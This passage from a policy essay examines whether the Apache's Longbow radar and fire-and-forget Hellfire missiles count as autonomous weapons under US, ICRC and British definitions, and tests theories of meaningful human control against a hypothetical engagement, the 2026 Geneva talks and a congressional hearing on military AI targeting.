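In all three cases, a crew could use the best procedure available, so the missile could count as semi-autonomous. The seeker's software may reject some of the other vehicles, which would improve the odds, but the directive doesn't specify what odds are good enough.

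The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what they are *intended* to do. A missile that searches for its target and hits the wrong lorry can evidently attack something nobody selected, but it remains semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to do so. The directive classes such an event as an unintended engagement, which should be made less likely, but does not treat it as a reason to reclassify the weapon.

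Whether the missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends heavily on tactics, which crews can change, as they did when they fired from cover in the mock battles of 1995, before the directive existed. Under the 2023 text, senior commanders must ensure that nobody uses a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval. To do so here, they would have to know which tactics crews were using and decide how crowded an area must be before the missile no longer qualifies as semi-autonomous.

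### What a semi-autonomous weapon must still do

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and of three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, although the department wants a written record of why the exemption applies. They still have to meet several requirements:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
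- The armed forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the operator intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator.
- The controls must make clear what the operator does and what the machine does, and give feedback on the system's status.
- Crews must learn the limits of the automation as well as how to use it.
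- Lawyers must review the weapon before the department buys or modifies it.

The directive does not define "appropriate", so the first requirement is hard to fail and the others are more useful. In 2017 the Apache gave missiles a wrong target velocity without warning the gunner, which fails any ordinary reading of the rule on feedback. To meet the third requirement, the Longbow Hellfire would have to give up the attack if it found no suitable target, because it cannot receive more input after launch. Public descriptions of the missile do not explain what it does in that case.

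The directive also requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit. If those personnel include the crew, the crew should know the rule that ranks their targets. But the phrase could equally mean only engineers and test officers, in which case the department could comply without telling the crew about the rule.

Getting these requirements into the project is a further problem for new recognition software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, studied the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They followed a hypothetical AI project and a hypothetical ordinary software project through the planning stage and checked at each step whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support.

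The procedure provided a workable basis for delivering software in stages and for testing AI, but the controls for human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents rather than included in the steps a project office has to follow. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices have to rely on their own inconsistent interpretations. For instance, one office might measure how often crews accept a wrong label, while another measures only how often the software is right. They recommend a separate branch of the procedure for AI.

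The study has limits as evidence about weapons. The projects were imaginary, the rules are those of November 2025, and Directive 3000.09 is not in its list of the main documents that project offices use. It shows a gap in the written procedure, which a good project office could fill by itself. The study has little relevance to the Longbow radar, because the Army bought the radar long before the procedure existed, but it is highly relevant to any aided target recognition software the Army might add to the Apache.

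### Two other definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a broader definition. Under its 2021 position, an autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person launches or activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger the attack when they detect something that matches a general description of a target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator therefore may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

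The ICRC's definition is close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but it has no separate category for semi-autonomous weapons and no clause about tactics. Classification under it depends on whether a person or the sensor selected the object that the missile hit, regardless of whether the army trained its crews to fire only when the area was probably clear.

Britain, which also flies the Apache, has used a far narrower definition. Its 2017 military doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent and choose a course of action to achieve it. By that standard, a missile that searches for a tank-shaped echo is automated, even if the crew know little about where it will land. Hardly any existing weapon would count as autonomous, so rules about autonomous weapons would apply to almost none of them. Britain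 has since put more weight on human involvement suited to the context, so the 2017 wording is best read as an example of how narrow a state's definition can be.

### Three shots under three definitions

Suppose an Apache crew fire Longbow Hellfires in three ways. First, the gunner identifies an enemy tank through the camera sight, and the missile locks on before launch. Second, the crew accept all 16 targets on the radar's list in 30 seconds, and each missile locks on before launch. Third, the crew fire from behind a ridge at a radar symbol, and the missile finds its target after launch.

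| Shot | US directive, 2023 | ICRC | Britain, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank identified by sight, locked before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| 16 targets accepted from the list | Semi-autonomous, if accepting a symbol counts as selecting it | Probably not autonomous, because a person approves each target | Not autonomous |
| Fired from cover, target found after launch | Semi-autonomous, if the crew selected a particular vehicle and their tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only that one | Arguably autonomous, because the seeker may choose what to hit | Not autonomous |

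These are interpretations, and no court or official body is known to have ruled on any of the three shots.

The second shot is not clearly autonomous under any of the definitions. They are meant to identify machines that attack without a person's approval, and are poorly suited to identifying approval given with little thought.

The third shot causes the most disagreement. If the crew picked out one vehicle and the seeker finds that same vehicle, a person chose the target, and the ICRC's definition probably doesn't apply. If the vehicle has moved and the seeker locks onto another, the missile selected the target. The crew can't know at launch which will happen, so it seems more sensible to classify the shot by everything the seeker could attack than by what it hit.

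### What the law of war requires of the crew

International humanitarian law (the law of war) requires armed forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the most detailed treaty on these duties, and it also requires states to review new weapons.

| Duty | Who has to comply | What it means for a crew with only a radar class |
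|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only military targets | The warring parties and everyone who carries out attacks for them | They need good reason to believe that the vehicle is military |
| Proportionality: no attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Those who plan, approve or carry out the attack | They need an estimate of who is near the vehicle, which the class does not provide |
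| Precautions: do everything feasible to check the target, and call off the attack if it proves wrong | Mainly those who plan or decide on the attack, which can include the crew | They have to use the camera, a drone or a scout if they reasonably can |
| Legal review: check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all uses | The state that develops or buys it | They have no part in the review, but should receive any limits it sets |

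Under these duties, a crew may still use a radar class as evidence. If scouts have just watched a tank company drive into an empty valley and the radar then shows ten tracked vehicles there, the crew have good reason, mostly from the scouts' report, to believe that the ten are tanks. The label "wheeled" for a vehicle on a road out of a town is much weaker evidence of a military target, because the vehicle could be a bus.

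"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a crew need not climb into anti-aircraft fire to look at every target. But if nobody can check a vehicle, the crew must still decide whether they already know enough to attack it, and they must not fire if they don't. Lawyers judge that decision by what a reasonable crew would have known at the time, not by what an investigator discovers later.

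Fire-and-forget missiles also limit when a crew can act on the duty to call off an attack. If the crew spot a bus after firing the third missile in a salvo of 16, they can hold back the other 13 but cannot recall the first three. They must therefore check before each launch, which is the stage at which the radar and the missile are meant to save them time.

### The treaty the United States has not ratified

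The United States signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the treaty's rules do not bind it as treaty law. Among the other countries that fly Apaches, Israel and India are not parties, while Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are.

The difference is limited, since the United States accepts that distinction and proportionality bind all states as customary law. Customary law arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The United States also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, though not every detail of the treaty's wording.

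The protocol requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian use, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual, which now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This improves the written rule, but an Apache crew must still decide whether a radar label is enough information to overcome the presumption. That depends on an error rate that nobody has published.

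The United States also does not accept that customary law obliges it to review new weapons, but it reviews them as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires reviews for semi-autonomous weapons and covers modifications, so a new target recogniser on an old helicopter should get one. In this respect the American rule is at least as broad as the treaty's. Its weakness is that the Pentagon can change it unilaterally, and may already have done so.

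### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including the United States, and all of them must consent to any new step.

At its Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop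 international 'killer robots' pact*).

Support for binding rules was broad. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Some formal sessions had also been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

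Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC's disappointment seems more justified, because the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and they ended the year with a plan to continue drafting. The experts had at least agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference.

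It is unclear whether those elements would cover existing missiles such as the Longbow Hellfire. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. A definition based on what a weapon does, like the ICRC's, would provide no obvious basis for exempting a missile because it is old. States that already own thousands of such missiles have a strong reason to want an exemption, which the American clause about tactics would give them.

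Even the ICRC's proposed rules would probably restrict the Longbow Hellfire instead of banning it. The ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its suggested restrictions include limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians. Under these rules, a crew might still fire from cover at a tank regiment in open country, but probably not at a wheeled vehicle near a town. However, a new protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and the United States, whose army has the most Apaches, was among the states that opposed a binding text.

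## Is approving a machine-ranked list meaningful human control?

"Meaningful human control" became a theme of the Geneva talks in May 2014. Article 36, a British campaign group, had introduced the phrase a year earlier in a report on UK policy on autonomous weapons. States have since agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, that is all they agree on, and even supporters of the phrase dispute what it requires.

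Some people see meaningful human control as a way to make sure armies obey the existing law of war. Others want it as an additional rule, so that an attack could follow every existing rule and still be illegal because nobody really controlled it. On that view, a crew that accepted 16 radar symbols without thinking would have done something wrong even if all 16 turned out to be enemy tanks.

Both camps agree that control isn't meaningful when a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, take this example from Peter Asaro, who opposes autonomous weapons, and accept his point. An Apache crew with a ranked list knows more than the person in the room, but may not know enough for its control to be meaningful.

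### Choosing with enough information

Horowitz, a political scientist, and Scharre, who had led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They looked at how people control existing weapons and arrived at three conditions:

- The operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon.
- The operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful.
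- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operator, so that the operator can control its use effectively.

They point to current practice. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or planes without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting their rules, switching them on and monitoring them.

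Horowitz and Scharre count all of this as meaningful control. They also accept fire-and-forget missiles that nobody can recall, provided a trained operator understands how the missile will behave and what its limits are. They do not require each person to know everything. A pilot may rely on the staff who chose the target, but not blindly.

CNAS (2015) was more cautious in a statement to the UN that April. It offered these ideas as a description of how people control existing weapons and left open whether states should adopt the concept.

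The American diplomats who warned the UN against reflexive approval said in the same statement that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". Firlej and Taeihagh, who quote the statement, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is justified trust in how the machine performs. An Apache crew that accepts a radar's target list without checking it relies heavily on indirect control. Without a published error rate, outsiders cannot tell whether that trust is justified.

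Recent official statements set a lower standard than Horowitz and Scharre's test. In spring 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, 2026). That may be true, but a person who presses a button when a light comes on also makes a decision of a sort. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a Pentagon memo from January "apparently" dropped the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons.

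### When approval is empty

Article 36 set out its own conditions in 2013, and Horowitz and Scharre reproduce them:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why someone or something suggested each object as a target.
- **Action:** a person has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

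The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, proposed a stricter minimum in 2014:

- The commander or operator is fully aware of the situation in the target area and can react to anything that has changed since the planning.
- They think actively about the attack, and have time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and who else it might harm.
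- They can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded ICRAC, has written that ranked lists are a particular problem because hurried operators tend to accept the top entry. He doesn't reject every machine-made list, but he wants the operator to have enough time and attention to deliberate about what is on it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the same worry more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which also covers medicine and other civilian fields. They write that a person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it in order to intervene. Badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

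A Longbow crew can lack the understanding before launch and the power after it.

In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues against newer systems, warning that an operator could approve a faulty recommendation in seconds and that people find errors harder to detect as systems get faster. Her article is about AI in general and does not measure how often operators miss such errors.

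### Control along the chain

The Dutch legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has argued that the debate pays too much attention to the person who fires. Before a pilot takes off, other people have set the mission's aims, studied the targets, chosen the weapon and estimated the harm to civilians. On this view, much of the control that matters happens during this planning.

Mark Roorda goes further and argues that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon even if nobody approves the attack itself, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. In his view, commanders must follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, and so use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are to blame. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell disagree and want a person to decide on each attack shortly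 before it happens.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, think Roorda is right about distance but too confident about procedures. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug lacks control because they would do the same thing even if they had a very good reason not to.

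The Delft philosophers apply this to a whole system of people and machines, and require two things:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

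Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. The philosophers use the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures showed snow. It gave the right answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. By the same reasoning, a crew that has destroyed 15 military vehicles hasn't shown that its system tracks the difference between military and civilian ones.

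Tracing can fail even if everybody means well. Programmers may know a machine's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Then nobody both understands the machine and feels responsible for its use. This could easily happen with the Longbow if engineers know how often it mislabels vehicles but the crews who answer for the shots don't.

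The philosophers also think that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this unduly difficult. A Longbow crew's check should include learning the rule used to rank targets. Commanders would also need to learn a lot. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom the philosophers cite, lists six matters for a general to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it complies with the law where it will be used and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

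### Sixteen targets in 40 seconds

In an invented engagement, scouts see about 15 enemy army lorries carrying ammunition along a valley road. No friendly troops are nearby, so the ground commander approves an attack on the column along one stretch of the road instead of discussing each target.

Ten minutes later, an Apache crew behind a ridge scans the road. The radar lists 16 vehicles, all labelled "wheeled". The crew can't see any of them, accepts all 16 in 40 seconds and fires a Longbow Hellfire at each. Fifteen missiles hit army lorries. The other hits a farmer's lorry that had caught up with the column, and kills the driver.

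The radar made no classification error, since the farmer's lorry does have wheels.

| Test | Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decision | Yes, as far as the column is concerned |
| | Enough information to ensure lawfulness | Doubtful, because the report was ten minutes old and the road was open |
| | Tested weapon and trained crew | Probably |
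| Article 36 | Information, including why each object is on the list | No, unless the crew knew the ranking rule and had checked for other traffic |
| | Action by a person | Yes |
| | Accountability | Yes, if an investigator can establish who approved what |
| ICRAC | Full awareness of the area | No |
| | Time to deliberate | No, if each vehicle needed its own decision |
| | A way to stop the attack | Only before launch |
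| Roorda | Proper targeting procedure | Yes, if the commander had considered civilian traffic |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking | Yes for the column, no for the farmer's lorry |
| | Tracing | Yes, if the commander or the crew understood the radar's limits and accepted responsibility |

Whether the crew had enough time depends largely on how many decisions they made. If they made 16, they had 2.5 seconds for each. But Article 36 accepts that a single attack can include several objects, and one could argue that the crew made only one decision, to attack the column. On that view, they had ten minutes to consider it and spent the 40 seconds carrying it out.

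This defence is unconvincing because the crew didn't know where the column ended, and that is why the farmer died. Approving a group makes sense only if somebody has checked that everything on the list belongs to the group.

The length of the list also matters, because evidence that seems good enough for one shot can be far too weak for 16. Suppose each vehicle on a list of 16 had an independent 95 per cent chance of being military. The probability that all 16 were military would be 0.95^16, or 44 per cent, so the crew would more likely than not hit at least one civilian vehicle. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole list, they would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each vehicle.

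The result under the tracking condition is mixed. If the whole column had been farmers' lorries, the scouts would presumably have said so and there would have been no attack, so the system of scouts, commander, crew and radar did respond to whether the column was military or civilian. But if any one of the army lorries had been a civilian lorry, the crew would still have fired at it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond well enough for its purpose, but they don't specify how well that is.

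| If this had been different | Horowitz and Scharre | Article 36 and ICRAC | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew had only the list, with no report from scouts | Not enough information | Fails both | Fails tracking |
| The enemy had closed the road to civilians, and the commander knew it | Passes | Article 36 might accept it, but ICRAC would not | Probably passes tracking |
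| A scout was still watching and could stop each launch | Passes | Much closer to both | Probably passes tracking |
| The crew looked at each lorry through the camera for 20 seconds | Passes | Article 36 would probably accept it, but ICRAC would still want a way to stop the missiles | Passes tracking if the camera shows the difference |

The closed road is like a measure that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for self-driving cars. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, planners can give it a separate lane. A commander can likewise keep a radar that can't recognise civilian lorries away from roads where there might be some. This would take none of the crew's time, whereas looking at each of 16 lorries for 20 seconds would take more than five minutes, most of it in view of the enemy.

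Horowitz and Scharre's test is stricter than it first seems. A crew that had only the list would fail it, and the crew in the original case probably fails too, because a rough count of vehicles on an open road is soon out of date. Critics therefore don't need ICRAC's standard to object to this attack. The real disagreement is over cases such as the closed road, where the crew has seen nothing but has good reason to believe that every vehicle is military. It seems reasonable to call that control, as long as the crew's reason comes from something other than the list.

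### Do existing weapons set the standard?

Horowitz and Scharre reply to ICRAC that people have used weapons without full knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be recalled. They argue that a definition almost no weapon in history could meet does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons. They also think states would reject any definition that excluded uncontroversial weapons, including some that make civilian casualties less likely.

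They are right that no commander ever has full awareness. The rock is a weaker example, because it lands within a few seconds, usually on something the thrower can see. A Hellfire fired from six kilometres flies for about half a minute towards something the crew may never have seen. The more the situation can change during the flight, the more it matters that nobody can stop the weapon.

The argument about civilian casualties is also stronger for some weapons than for others. A guided missile is much safer for a farmer near the column than a barrage of unguided rockets. The Longbow Hellfire, however, supplemented a laser-guided missile that was already precise. Its advantages over that missile are good military reasons to have it, but they don't show that it makes civilians safer.

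Critics' more basic objection is that long use of a weapon doesn't prove that people control it. In a 2021 study of air defence systems, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had left operators with little real say over particular shots, and that armed forces had come to treat this as normal without openly debating it.

Horowitz and Scharre write that defensive systems of this kind have operated for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness. But in a footnote they cite the American Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, as a real example of the accountability gap that worries critics. The lack of controversy may only mean that few people were examining these systems.

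The precedent is good evidence of what states think the law allows, because it shows what they have long done and accepted. But it is poor evidence of what an operator knew or could have prevented, which depends on the facts of each engagement.

The Apache fits the critics' account fairly well. The radar, its doubled range and the missiles that lock on after launch each made it easier to attack something the crew had not looked at. DOT&E's public reports don't measure how much crews knew about their targets. But there is no sign that anyone meant to lower a standard.

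The critics also object to placing control in the chain because, if many people share it, each can assume that somebody else has checked, as the Apache leader and the ground commander seem to have done in 1991. Defenders of the chain can answer that having a person in the cockpit was not enough then either, since the leader was looking at the vehicles when he fired.

Tracing is supposed to ensure that someone remains responsible, but the condition as worded is easy to meet. One engineer who understood the radar and felt responsible for it could satisfy it years before the farmer set out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want more, because they write that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. That person would have to be able to act before the missile is fired.

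Another awkward result of their theory is that if the commander had wanted to destroy everything on the road, farmers included, the attack would have been under meaningful human control, because it would have tracked his reasons perfectly. The philosophers accept this and hold that control makes it clear who is to blame, but does not make an attack right. So even a crew with complete control over a ranked list could use it to commit a crime.

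### The September 2026 hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. It mainly concerned software that helps headquarters choose targets, not software in helicopter cockpits. One such program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, identifies possible targets and queues them for commanders to consider, according to Lyngaas.

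The subject had drawn attention earlier in the year, after a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. UN and Iranian officials said that at least 168 people died. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval site and had once been inside its compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated them (Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026)).

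US military investigators said that American forces had probably carried out the strike on the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped to select the school, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by the time of the hearing. In November, Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and excessive reliance on Maven were contributing factors in the air war on Iran. Because this account is second-hand, it is weak evidence about Maven's part in any particular strike.

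Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. She also said AI in Ukraine had cut the time taken for some decisions from hours to minutes. She wanted tests of how systems perform under realistic time pressure, whether operators can interrupt them and whether investigators can trace decisions afterwards.

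Other witnesses focused on what happens after a strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to check whether its AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, said that some AI systems may be hard to audit. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch pointed out that the public has often learned about military AI from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments.

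The concern about time is even stronger in a cockpit, where a crew may have seconds instead of minutes. Mysyshyn's proposed tests would work for an Apache with almost no changes. Brown's complaint also applies here, since it was an opposition politician who made the South Korean radar results public.

Outdated information is mainly a problem for headquarters. The Minab school had been separate from the base for years and had its own website, so staff could have checked it long before the war. A radar echo is only seconds old when a helicopter crew receives it, but crews also use preplanned points and tracks from a network, which can be out of date.

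Feldstein warned against blaming AI for everything. AI can help people verify intelligence and notice changes in images, and it works within limits that people set, such as how much civilian harm a commander will accept. Mysyshyn made the related point that if rules treat certain demographic traits as grounds for attack, AI would apply those rules without correcting them. The Longbow ranks vehicles and aircraft rather than people, but its software also applies whatever priorities its designers chose, including bad ones.

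The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004 that did not involve AI. The American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An Apache crew several kilometres away would have struggled to see that expression, even through the camera sight, and a radar symbol could not have shown it.

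Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties should state whether AI played a part. This would be useful, but it might not cover the farmer's lorry. The Longbow dates from the 1990s, and the Pentagon could well decide that its ranking software isn't AI. The report would then record the farmer's death without mentioning that he had been on a machine-ranked list.
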